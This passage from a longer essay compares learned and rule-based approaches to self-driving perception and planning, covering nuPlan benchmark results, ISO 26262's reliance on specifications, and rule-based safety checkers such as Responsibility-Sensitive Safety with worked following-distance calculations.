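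Ross Girshick and colleagues came closer to changing one part at a time with a detector they published in 2014. It used an existing method to propose regions of a picture that might contain an object, then described each region with a deep network. On a standard test with 20 kinds of object, its average precision was 53.7 per cent, compared with 35.1 per cent for an earlier system that used the same method of proposing regions but hand-designed features. The comparison still favours the network somewhat, because Girshick and colleagues had first trained it on the ImageNet photographs.

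Deep networks took longer to show an advantage in detecting pedestrians. In 2014, Rodrigo Benenson and colleagues compared more than 40 detectors on the Caltech benchmark and found that deep networks did about as well as two older families of methods. Deep networks have since overtaken the older methods. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks* takes it as given that they outperform traditional computer vision at this task, and its experiments compare four deep networks with one another.

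These results are strong evidence that a training program with enough data produces better visual features than people can design. The rankings do not show whether the best detector is good enough to drive with. For example, a detector that misses two people in three would still miss one in three if its misses were halved.

### Planning from a ready-made list

If learning works better because nobody can describe a pedestrian in pixels, its advantage should shrink when the software receives a list of pedestrians instead. The nuPlan benchmark, which draws on more than 1,300 hours of recorded human driving, makes it possible to check this. The planner under test receives a detailed map and the position, size and speed of everything around the car, but no camera images.

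With such inputs, people can write useful driving rules. The Intelligent Driver Model, which traffic researchers published in 2000, is a formula for following another car. When both cars are travelling at the same speed, v, it gives an acceleration of

a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − ((s₀ + vT)/s)²]

In this formula, a is the highest acceleration the driver would choose, v₀ the speed she would drive on an empty road, s the gap to the car in front, s₀ the gap she keeps at a standstill and T the time gap she likes to keep. A further term accounts for cars travelling at different speeds. Suppose a = 1.5 metres per second squared, v₀ = 13.9 metres per second, s₀ = 2 metres and T = 1.5 seconds. At 10 metres per second and a gap of 20 metres, the formula gives an acceleration of almost zero, so the car holds its speed. If the gap shrinks to 15 metres, the acceleration is −0.8 metres per second squared, which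 is gentle braking. Anyone can check whether a program follows this rule, provided another part of the system has already found the car in front.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues extended this formula in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) and won that year's nuPlan competition. Their rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, searches the map for a sequence of lane centrelines to follow. It then generates 15 plans by combining five target speeds with three positions (on the centreline, or a metre to the left or right of it). It simulates each plan with all other road users continuing to move as they are, scores the results for progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules, and chooses the best. If the chosen plan still leads to a simulated collision within two seconds, the planner brakes hard.

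In nuPlan's closed-loop test, the simulator carries out the plan, and the planner has to continue from wherever the car ends up. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, time to collision, compliance with the speed limit and comfort. A serious failure, such as a collision, reduces the score for that scenario to zero. The researchers' poster, *Common Misconceptions in Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), reports scores of 92 for PDM-Closed and 73, 54 and 44 for the three learned planners.

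Dauner and colleagues also ran the open-loop test, which measures only how closely a plan matches what the human driver did next. The ranking reversed, with PDM-Closed scoring 44 and a learned planner called PDM-Open scoring 86. PDM-Open ignores other road users. It uses only the centreline and the car's own recent movement, which are usually enough to predict a human driver's path but are a poor basis for driving. When it drove in the simulator, it scored 54, so a learned planner can do very well on a test of imitation and still drive badly.

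Learned planners have improved since. *Diffusion Planner* and *FlowDrive* learn from recordings of human drivers. *CaRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program drives in simulation and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Apple's GIGAFLOW learned in a similar way, in simulated traffic where it drove every car. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines FlowDrive with PDM-Closed and chooses between their plans at every step. All the scores below are for the same 1,118 scenarios, which come in two versions. In the first, the other cars repeat their recorded movements, and in the second, they react by following the Intelligent Driver Model.

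| Planner | Source of its behaviour | Score, recorded traffic | Score, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Written rule | 75.6 | 77.3 |
| PDM-Closed | Written rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Human driving | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| FlowDrive | Human driving | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| CaRL | Reward in simulation | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| GIGAFLOW | Reward in simulation | not reported | 93.8 |
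| Mosaic | Written rules and learned planner | 95.6 | 94.2 |

In 2023 it was fair to say that rules beat learning at planning, but the learned planner GIGAFLOW now outscores PDM-Closed, a simple rule-based program from that year, in traffic that reacts to the car. Its lead is less than two points, far smaller than the gap in image recognition, and the other learned planners in the table still score below PDM-Closed. Rule-based planners have improved too, and *RAD-LAD* (2026) includes a newer one that significantly outperforms PDM-Closed.

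Many published scores for learned planners also depend partly on rules. Adding a stage that adjusts the planner's plans or chooses among them raises FlowDrive's score in traffic that reacts to the car from 85.4 to 93.0, and Diffusion Planner's from 82.8 to 92.9. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) excludes planners that rely heavily on such a stage, because their scores do not show how well the learned part performs alone.

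The nuPlan benchmark gives PDM-Closed some advantages. PDM-Closed chooses plans with a scoring function much like nuPlan's own, and in the version of the benchmark where other cars react, those cars follow the formula PDM-Closed is based on. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with cars controlled by a learned model, which behave more realistically, and the learned planners' scores clearly improved.

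An experiment by Look (2026) at Coburg University of Applied Sciences suggests that these advantages are only part of the explanation. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* tests sixteen planners that are built from textbook methods and do not copy nuPlan's scoring scheme. The best scored 90.0 in recorded traffic and 90.4 in reacting traffic. On a harder set of scenarios with reacting traffic, it scored 79.3, against 75.2 for PDM-Closed and 69.2 for Diffusion Planner without repairs. The scenarios in that set were chosen because PDM-Closed performs poorly on them, so a different rule-based planner makes a better comparison with the learned ones.

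Neither approach does well in unusual situations. On the interPlan benchmark, which contains highly interactive scenes unlike those in ordinary recordings, Le Large and colleagues report scores of 41.2 for PDM-Closed, 37.0 for FlowDrive without repairs and 54.1 for the two combined.

How a planner learns seems to matter as much as whether it learns. Planners that imitate people pick up their faults. *Plan-R1* (2025) shows a human driver and two learned planners speeding, while a third planner keeps to the limit after reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. This training requires someone to write down what counts as good driving, which is easier than writing down how to drive. A pedestrian detector lacks even a written standard for correct answers, because the only standard is what a human labeller would say.

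The planning results therefore support a limited case for learning. Learning has a large advantage when the input is raw sensor data, but its advantage is small and depends on the test when the input is a tidy list and people can state the goal.

### The case for learning the whole chain

Advocates of end-to-end driving would say that nuPlan hides the problem by supplying the list of objects, which perception software has to produce in a real car. A planner that receives only this list cannot use any information it omits. An entry for a pedestrian might consist of ten numbers for her position, size, speed and direction, while her patch of the camera image had 12,000 values. Those values may show whether she is looking at the car or at her phone, which the ten numbers leave out. Developers can add an eleventh number for attention, but someone has to think of it first.

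*Computer vision is badly defined*, an essay by a developer from the start-up Perceptive Automata, goes further and argues that a label's accuracy matters less than whether it helps the car decide what to do, while the usual training methods reward only accuracy. The developer hopes that training perception, planning and control together would solve this, because perception could then learn to provide whatever planning can use.

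Tesla makes the argument with more confidence. In October 2025 its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, defended the company's end-to-end design in a post on X. He argued that human values are very hard to put into code and easier to learn from data, and that nobody can properly define the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning. In one of his examples, a car has to choose between driving through a large puddle and using an empty oncoming lane. In another, some chickens want to cross the road and some geese want to stay where they are. An engineer would struggle to design a list of objects that also records what each animal intends to do. With a single network, training can adjust every stage, from the camera to the steering, according to how well the car drives.

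He also argued that this approach copes better with the endless variety of rare situations, because a developer can add data instead of rules. In academia, Ullrich and colleagues share part of this view. They think planning software will have to move away from decision trees and "if this, then that" structures to cope with the complexity of the real world.

A short list discards information, and Look's study addresses whether a planner drives better when it has that information. Look used UniAD, a well-known research model from 2023, in which a learned planner receives both the results and the internal features of the parts for tracking, mapping and forecasting. He froze the model and replaced only the final planner. His sixteen textbook planners had less information than the one they replaced, since they received UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road outlines, without a detailed map.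 They passed their plans to the same controller.

He tested them in HUGSIM, a simulator that recreates real drives as realistic camera images and inserts extra cars. Across 436 scenarios, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher, and the best reached 41.8. That planner first searches for a path the car can physically follow around obstacles, then adjusts speed and position along it to avoid where other cars are likely to be. In the 80 scenarios where the inserted car was standing still, UniAD's planner hit it in 31 and the best textbook planner hit it in 13.

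The textbook planner's caution explains only some of the difference. It pulls away more slowly, but its advantage was greatest in the scenarios where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and in 31 of these the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception. Look concludes that UniAD's planner caused those 31 crashes. In another 131 runs both planners hit a car, so the fault could lie with either perception or planning.

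UniAD's planner could use information that the textbook planner could not, but this evidently did not help in these runs. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports that adding a layer to refine and carry out the plans of another end-to-end model, VAD, cut collisions from 8.2 to 5.6 per kilometre on 220 simulated routes.

But UniAD is only one model, and no longer among the best. In results that Look cites for the same scenarios, a 2026 end-to-end model called WA-JEPA scored 44.9, higher than every textbook planner. The simulator inserted only cars, so the study provides little evidence about reading a pedestrian's intentions, where the end-to-end argument is most plausible. When an inserted car steered towards the test car, the textbook planner had no advantage over UniAD's own planner, because UniAD's forecasts did not anticipate the turn. The textbook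 planner scored 12.9 and UniAD's planner scored 13.9, which is not a meaningful difference.

The claim that rules do not scale has less published support. Elluswamy illustrated it with video clips of Tesla's software handling a puddle and a flock of geese, but the clips do not show how often that software fails or whether a system with separate modules would have failed in the same situations. A proper comparison would give both designs the same sensors, the same data and a similar amount of engineering, then count their failures on the same roads. Companies have little reason to build a second system for such a test.

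Training one network to do the whole task may also need far more data. Nvidia engineers had trained a network to steer directly from camera images by 2016, and Salay and colleagues noted a year later that such a design in some cases needs exponentially more examples than one with programmed components. Suppose three modules must each distinguish 100 situations. Developers who train them separately need to cover 300 cases, but a single network may have to cover a million (100 × 100 × 100) if every combination calls for a different response. Real traffic is more regular than that, and companies with large fleets have a great deal of data, so this worst case may never arise. Salay and colleagues nevertheless recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end learning, because the standard is written for systems with a stable structure of components that engineers can examine.

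Waymo takes an intermediate approach. In December 2025 the company described a driving model whose parts pass learned internal signals to one another, so training can adjust them all together. The model also produces an explicit description of objects and roads, which Waymo uses in simulation and to check the car's decisions as it drives.

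## The case for requiring a specification, and what is lost without one

A detector that finds more pedestrians than any earlier one can still be very hard to approve under ISO 26262, because approval depends mainly on how engineers developed the software. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), the standard's principle is roughly that sufficiently rigorous development makes the remaining risk from software failures acceptably low. Much of that rigour consists of checking the software against written requirements.

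### From a safety goal to a line of code

Engineers first list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and rate the risk of each from A, the lowest, to D. A higher rating calls for more thorough methods. The engineers then set a safety goal for each hazard and refine it, step by step, into requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write the code.

Suppose a faulty anti-lock system could release the brakes when no wheel is slipping. The safety goal is that this must not happen. The next requirement down is that the system may release pressure only when a wheel is close to locking. Below that, engineers put a number on "close", such as a wheel speed more than 20 per cent below the speed of the car. The software requirement is then to release if

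v_wheel < 0.8 × v_car

and the program needs one line for it.

Engineers draw this process as a V, which Koopman says machine learning breaks. The left side runs down from the safety requirements to the design of individual software units. The right side runs back up from testing each unit, through testing units together, to testing the whole software against its safety requirements. On the way down, a reviewer verifies each level against the one above.

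If the programmer types 0.98 instead of 0.8, the reviewer can see that the line doesn't match the requirement. A test can also catch the mistake. At a car speed of 20 metres a second and a wheel speed of 19, the system should not release the brakes, because the wheel speed is above the threshold of 16 (0.8 × 20), but the faulty program releases them because its threshold is 19.6 (0.98 × 20). Once both checks have passed, engineers can trace the line of code back to the hazard and include that trace in the safety case.

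Now take automatic braking for pedestrians. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a minimal version with two components, a learned pedestrian detector and a braking controller with fixed logic. Engineers can refine the controller's share of the safety goal to the end. With braking at 6 metres per second squared and a delay of half a second, the car must brake when the distance to a reported pedestrian falls to

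v²/12 + v/2

plus some margin. At 13.9 metres a second this gives the familiar 23 metres. The detector's share might begin as "report every pedestrian within 40 metres". The next level down should say which arrangements of pixel values count as a pedestrian, and there the refinement stops.

Engineers in the industry also describe difficulty in turning a safety limit for the whole system into requirements for the automated driving software and its annotated data. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports on seven group interviews with 19 practitioners from five companies. One participant described starting from a limit such as one collision in a billion hours and dividing it among smaller and smaller parts of the system. Another said that this still works for conventional parts but is hard to follow for the automated driving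 software. A third could estimate how accurate perception had to be, but not how precisely annotators should draw bounding boxes, because that depends on how the developers' software uses them.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) extends the complaint to ISO 21448, saying that both standards assume that exhaustive, well-defined requirements exist. This criticism seems too harsh for ISO 21448, which provides for gaps in the specification and for unknown scenarios. The paper also says that the industry has no standard procedure for arguing that learned perception is safe. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, is meant to narrow that gap.

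### Why a million examples are not a specification

The condition on wheel speed defines the correct output for every pair of speeds, including pairs nobody has tried, whereas a million labelled images define it only for those images. Salay and Czarnecki consider this the decisive difference. A specification is useful for safety because it covers a potentially infinite set of cases, while a training set is always finite, may be unrepresentative, and tends to contain few of the dangerous cases.

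Training is no substitute for verification. It adjusts the model to match the labels as closely as possible, so a match afterwards is not an independent check. If annotators label people in wheelchairs as vehicles, the model's error falls as it learns to do the same, and held-out images labelled by the same annotators won't reveal the problem. Verification would need a definition of a pedestrian that does not come from the labels.

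As Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262, engineers must also carefully assess every failed test of a software unit, at every risk level. The standard allows a low failure rate in hardware because nobody can prevent all random breakdowns, but a programmer can repair any software error on a known input. The detector that missed 100 of 10,000 people fits neither case, because it will miss the same 100 every time, as faulty code would, but its developers do not expect to eliminate every miss.

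Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, compare the failure rates a safety standard allows with the error rates of learned models. At its strictest level, IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 descends, allows a safety function to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Learned models for common classification tasks get between one in ten and one in 1,000 cases wrong, which is 10 to 10,000 times as many. The comparison is rough, because the targets, as they note, formally apply only to random hardware faults, and because a car takes many successive images of a pedestrian. If a detector missed 1 per cent of people at random in each image, it would miss the same person in three successive images only once in a million. But a woman carrying a sheet of plywood looks odd in all three images,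 so a detector that misses her in one is more likely to miss her in the others.

### Which methods still work

Salay and Czarnecki identify two obstacles, first the missing specification and second that people cannot interpret many trained models. For example, a weather model built as a Bayesian network may have parts labelled "temperature" and "precipitation type", which a meteorologist can inspect, whereas a deep network has only its parameters to inspect.

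Salay and Czarnecki examined how these obstacles affect the standard by going through all the software requirements in its 2011 edition. The requirements list 83 methods, of which 34 concern single software units, the level at which Salay and Czarnecki assume developers will use machine learning.

| Methods for a software unit | Number | Use with a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Notations for the design | 4 | Developers already use all of them |
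| Design and coding principles | 10 | Written for languages such as C; do not apply |
| Ways to verify design and code | 8 | Two need a readable model; most others need new techniques |
| Types of test | 5 | Two carry over, two carry over in part, one drops out |
| Ways to derive test cases | 4 | Apply as far as there is a partial specification |
| Measures of test coverage | 3 | Need substitutes |

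The tests that carry over check a unit's interface and how much memory and computing time it uses. They don't depend on how the unit works inside. Testers can also inject faults, for example by altering some of a network's weights, though the technique depends on the type of model. But ISO 26262's rule against using one variable name for two purposes has no meaning for a network, because the values it computes have no names.

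In a code walk-through, colleagues go through a program step by step and ask whether each step makes sense. They could go through the multiplications in a neural network the same way, but they could not tell a sensible one from a mistake.

Coverage measures show how much of a program the tests have exercised. The simplified anti-lock rule has three branches, which release the pressure, leave it unchanged or restore it. At a car speed of 20 metres a second, wheel speeds of 15, 17 and 19 exercise all three. A typical image network performs the same operations on every image, so a single photograph of an empty car park can bring statement coverage close to 100 per cent. Researchers have proposed neuron coverage, which counts how many of the network's units the tests activate. This is a better measure of variety, but it can't be used to check whether any unit did what it should have. *Safely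 Entering the Deep* (2018) identifies inspection and structural coverage as practices that need special treatment for deep networks.

Static analysis examines a program without running it. The nearest equivalent for a network is a solver that tries to prove a property for every input in some range. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, note that such proofs are NP-hard for deep networks, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case as the network grows. An engineer also needs a property to prove, which for a pedestrian detector again requires at least part of a specification.

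Salay and colleagues (2017) found that about 40 per cent of the 34 unit-level techniques did not apply. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, cite the same analysis as showing that developers can use or adapt 70 per cent of the techniques that the standard highly recommends. The two figures do not quite match, since Salay and colleagues put the unusable share at about 40 per cent regardless of how strongly the standard recommends a technique. Salay and colleagues also found that most of the highly recommended techniques that carry over unchanged belong to the lower risk levels. Radlak and colleagues add that the analysis does not cover how well these techniques deal with the newly identified failure types.

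Salay and Czarnecki's later scores are more informative, because they separate the two obstacles. They gave a highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one and averaged the results over the four risk levels:

| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but nobody can interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

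A deep pedestrian detector has neither advantage. Salay and Czarnecki do not score that case, but its score cannot be better than the lower figure in each column, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain. These are shares of methods, not of the faults the methods would find.

### What engineers write instead

For most developers, the closest thing to a written definition of a pedestrian is the instructions they give to annotators. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations about these instructions. Some instructions left it unclear whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. One participant warned that annotators may differ in how they interpret even a seemingly clear instruction, such as to mark only the visible parts of an object.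 Another said that guidelines cannot be concise and also cover every detail, and a third said that each attempt to specify the exceptions uncovers more. The programmer who tried to write a pedestrian rule by hand had the same trouble with wheelchairs and reflections.

Cost-cutting makes the instructions worse. Participants described skipping early planning to save money, then finding that unusual cases were poorly covered. One said that correcting such annotation errors cost three times as much as labelling properly from the start.

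Even with good labels, engineers have to decide what kinds of examples they need and how many of each are enough. One participant in Habibullah and colleagues' study asked how anyone would divide up the possible appearances of "pedestrian children", whether by size in the image or by the conditions around them, to measure whether the data contained enough variety as well as enough children. Another asked whether finding every pedestrian would be good enough if half of all the reports were false alarms. It plainly wouldn't be for a car that brakes on each report, but the participants had trouble deciding what share between zero and half would be acceptable.

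The requirements that engineers do write go out of date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They found that teams retrain models and upgrade sensors faster than they revise the requirements and repeat the validation. After a few rounds, the requirements no longer describe the current system. A new camera may have a different range or field of view, for example, and if the team postpones recalibrating the software that combines its data with the lidar's, the two sensors may give different positions for the same object. One participant said that consumer crash tests are increasingly being adjusted country by country, which adds to the work of keeping requirements current.

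The studies agree, but they are not fully independent, because they share researchers and draw heavily on the Swedish car industry. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), which reports on other parts of the same interviews, lists the five companies in the 2023 study as three car makers, a supplier and an annotation company. The studies are good evidence of what engineers find difficult, but they don't measure how often a vague requirement led to a dangerous detector.

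### Recovering part of a specification

Salay and Czarnecki would still require engineers to write the strongest partial specification they can for a learned function, along with a specification of the data. A partial specification is a formal constraint that every answer must satisfy, but it doesn't always determine the answer.

Some constraints are necessary conditions, such as an upper limit on a pedestrian's height, which can rule an object out but cannot show that it is a pedestrian. Others are sufficient conditions. An upright object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly joined, is very likely a pedestrian, although a person in a wheelchair does not fit the description. An invariant describes a change that should make no difference:

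F(g(x)) = F(x)

Here F is the detector's yes-or-no answer for an image x, and g might add snow or move the person slightly to the right. Developers can use such constraints to generate extra training images, guide training, check the finished model or monitor its answers on the road.

It is hard to connect the words of a specification to pixels. The sufficient condition defines a pedestrian by legs, arms and heads, but nobody can define those in pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. A rule that pedestrians cannot be inside shop windows would exclude the woman reflected in the front of the bank, but only if the software could recognise a window. Salay and Czarnecki suggest other forms of specification for images, such as a jointed model of a body. These models still learn partly from examples, but people can inspect the result.

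Invariants avoid this problem, but someone must still decide how much change the software should tolerate, because heavy enough snow will hide any person. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) base the limit on human eyesight. They argue that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the software's.

They measured each change on a scale from 0, for one that people cannot see or that improves the picture, to 1. Then they showed images to about 2,000 people online, for a fifth of a second each, and asked whether there was a car. They tested eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and brightness, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each and five people judging every image. The limit was the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. For frost it was 0.84, which gives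 a requirement that a computer can check:

accuracy on images with frost up to 0.84 ≥ accuracy on the original images

A second kind of requirement compares the model's answers before and after the change, and needs no labels. None of the 13 image models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, though some came very close. ResNet-50, a widely used network, was right on 99.53 per cent of original images and 99.08 per cent of images with added noise. The largest drop in accuracy was from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent, in a model for small, low-resolution images after a change in contrast.

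This requirement is a specification of a kind, since it covers an unlimited number of images and a machine can test it. It is weaker than its slogan suggests because it compares a model only with its own performance on unaltered images. A detector that misses half of all pedestrians in clear weather will pass if frost makes it no worse. In one of Hu and colleagues' illustrations, a network passes although it gets only one image in three right, both before and after the change. The experiment covered a yes-or-no question about cars, not the position of a pedestrian. Its limits, such as 0.61 for frost on the low-resolution pictures, apply only to similar images, so a car maker would have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own cameras.

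Engineers have more success when perception supplies a measurement. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts, which state how far a learned module's output may stray from the truth. If x is the true state of the vehicle, e the environment and h the learned module, the contract M gives a set of permitted readings:

h(x, e) ∈ M(x)

Suppose a car is 0.3 metres left of the lane's centre, and the contract guarantees that the network's reading will be between 0.2 and 0.4 metres. Control engineers can then try to prove that the car stays in its lane for every reading in that range, without looking inside the network. Earlier work had built such contracts from data for lane keeping and aircraft landing. The guarantee holds only for the environments the contract covers, and the contract is easier to write because lane position is a number with a clear meaning.

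Sometimes engineers can also replace the requirement with one they can specify. Salay and Czarnecki argue that nobody can fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but engineers could specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and program it using lidar or radar. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so the second requirement covers the first. They acknowledge that the second requirement isn't enough if the car has to choose which of two obstacles to hit. Detecting obstacles also doesn't predict that a child on the kerb may run out, and someone still has to decide whether a drifting plastic bag counts as an obstacle.

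### Would hand-written vision code be any better?

Suppose a company took the demand for a specification literally and wrote its pedestrian detector by hand. It could use the programmer's first rule, which sets limits on a pedestrian's height and proportions, as the specification. Engineers could verify the program against this rule, but the specification would not be valid, because the car would still fail to recognise a man in a wheelchair.

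The missing definition of a pedestrian therefore comes from the task, and a programmer would face the same ambiguity over construction workers as an annotator. Many of the physical difficulties also come from the task, since an out-of-focus lens is a problem for any program that uses the picture. Radlak and colleagues cite a list of 1,470 hazards that could affect computer vision algorithms. Hu and colleagues worked from a checklist of the same length and judged 954 of its entries relevant to changes in a single image.

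Salay and Czarnecki's scores give a rough measure of how much machine learning adds to the loss of assurance methods. A hand-written detector without a valid specification falls in the first row of their table, which covers software that people can interpret. Half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply to it. Replacing it with a deep network cuts the verification share to a quarter or less and hardly changes the testing share. By these scores, the missing specification accounts for nearly all of the loss in testing, and the network's opacity accounts for a large part of the loss in verification.

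Opacity matters because reviewers can find mistakes in rules they can read, even without a specification. They know about pedestrians from everyday life, so a colleague who reads "at least 0.9 metres tall" may well ask about toddlers. A network has no such line to question. The contrast is less sharp for large programs. The older detector with 3,780 hand-designed features also had 3,780 learned weights, and few reviewers could have said whether a given weight was wrong.

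Mohseni and colleagues note that changes too small for people to see can also fool a deep network, which may give its wrong answer with high confidence. A written rule can change its answer abruptly too, such as one that counts a shape 0.60 times as wide as it is tall as a pedestrian but not a shape at 0.61. Testers can read that threshold in the rule and try shapes on both sides of it, but they have to search for the inputs at which a network's answer changes.

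A network can also come to depend on features of its training data that nobody intended it to use. If most of the training pictures with people in them were taken in daylight, it may learn that a bright picture is more likely to contain a person, a rule no programmer would write. Salay and Czarnecki would require developers to show that the features a model uses are causally related to its answer, but this again depends on being able to interpret the model. A small difference between the training setup and the car, such as the camera angle, can cause similar trouble.

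When a programmer changes one line of code, engineers can work out which other parts it affects and retest those. But Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce a structurally different model even from the same data, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment. Retraining the detector to recognise wheelchairs could make it worse at recognising cyclists. These problems make the validation backlog that Saeeda and Abraham's participants described harder to clear.

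A ban on learned perception would not supply the missing specification and would probably mean using a less accurate detector. Salay and Czarnecki propose a decision gate instead. If engineers can specify a safety requirement completely and a programmed component can meet it acceptably, they must program the component. Otherwise they may use machine learning, but they must choose the most interpretable model that can do the job and justify anything more opaque. For pedestrian detection, the gate leads to a learned model. For parts of planning, such as keeping a safe distance from the car in front, it would favour written rules. The narrow gaps on the nuPlan benchmark suggest that using such rules need not reduce performance much.

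## The case for surrounding learned functions with written rules

Under Salay and Czarnecki's gate, engineers must choose whether to program or train each component. They can also combine the two by training a component to propose actions and writing rules for which of those actions the car may carry out. They then need to specify only which proposals are too dangerous to act on, not how the learned component arrives at them. Fränzle's *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning* describes traditional safety mechanisms as a bridge between the performance of perception and the safety of the whole driving function, and such mechanisms can make a car safer than its least reliable part.

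### Proposing and checking

The classic form of this arrangement is the simplex architecture, which Hasuo (2022) describes in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. It has an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module. The advanced controller is designed for comfort and progress as well as safety, and it can be a black box. The baseline controller is simpler and designed mainly for safety. The decision module uses the advanced controller as much as possible, but switches to the baseline controller when the situation becomes critical.

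Suppose a learned planner in a car travelling at 20 metres a second produces a plan to follow a lorry at a distance of 15 metres. The decision module compares that gap with a written minimum, finds it too small and switches control to the baseline controller, which brakes. Engineers don't need to know why the planner produced such a short gap. If they can prove that the decision module always switches in time and that the baseline controller's response is always safe, the proof covers the whole car, including the learned planner, whose workings they can't interpret.

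Philip Koopman has long recommended this division of labour, which he calls doer/checker. The checker has to meet the strict safety standards, while the doer can be ordinary software. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver assistance systems, has published the best-known rules for a checker, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes them as core safety principles that "don't need to be learned".

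Several companies now pair a learned driving system with a second system. In NVIDIA's software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end model does the core driving alongside a conventional safety system. BMW's Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, calculates separate safety limits from the data of each sensor channel. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it switches to a safe fallback path when the car violates two or more of these limits.

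Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate layer in the car that verifies the driving model's paths. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, warns in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) against relying on a single end-to-end system because even the best AI models "still hallucinate". But Waymo (2026) calls its checking layer "AI-based". Such a checker may well catch the driving model's mistakes, but engineers cannot prove it correct as they could a short list of rules. They need the same kinds of evidence for it as for the model it checks.

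### Five rules and a following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out to turn the legal duty of care into mathematics. They started from five common-sense rules:

1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the car in front.
2. Leave other cars enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not insist on having priority if that would cause a crash.
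4. Drive more cautiously where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash that you can prevent without causing a different one.

The third rule means that a green light does not entitle a car to drive into another one that is stuck in the junction.

For the first rule, they calculated the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

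If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car, and ρ the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by at most a during that time and must then brake by at least b_min. The hardest braking it has to expect from the front car is b_max.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second, ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared, b_min is 4 and b_max is 8. During the response time the rear car covers 10.25 metres and may reach 21 metres a second. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop. The front car needs 25 metres, so

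d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

This is a gap of about two seconds, which many driving instructors also recommend. If the response time were 0.3 seconds, the minimum would fall to 34 metres.

The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as b_max while the rear car first speeds up and then brakes only at b_min. Because the rear car brakes more gently, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so it is enough to rule out a collision at those two moments. When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must respond within ρ seconds and keep braking until the gap is safe again. A car that starts at a safe distance and always responds this way will not hit the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold. Hasuo points out that this reduces a question about the future to a condition that software can check from present positions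 and speeds.

Similar rules cover sideways movement, junctions and pedestrians. A car in traffic applies them to each nearby road user separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that these limits never conflict. If they had also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, the car might have had to accelerate and brake at the same time.

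In a simplex design, the decision module checks the minimum distances and the baseline controller does the braking. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), control returns to the advanced controller only when the condition holds with a margin. If no rule covers a situation, Hasuo would let the advanced controller do its best. He argues that even an incomplete set of rules is worthwhile, because a proven rule stays proven and engineers can keep adding more. But he also says that there are a huge number of driving scenarios, so in an open context the car will sometimes face situations that no proven rule covers.

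### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the front car will not brake harder than b_max. If it brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car needs a gap of about 45 metres. With a gap of 40 metres, the rear car will hit the front car at roughly 6 metres per second if it brakes no harder than the rule requires. A higher b_max is safer but makes driving more timid. To allow for a front car that could stop instantly, the rear car would need to stay 65 metres back, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values.

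The car must also be able to brake as hard as b_min. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for wet or icy roads, but the car can use them only if it recognises those conditions.

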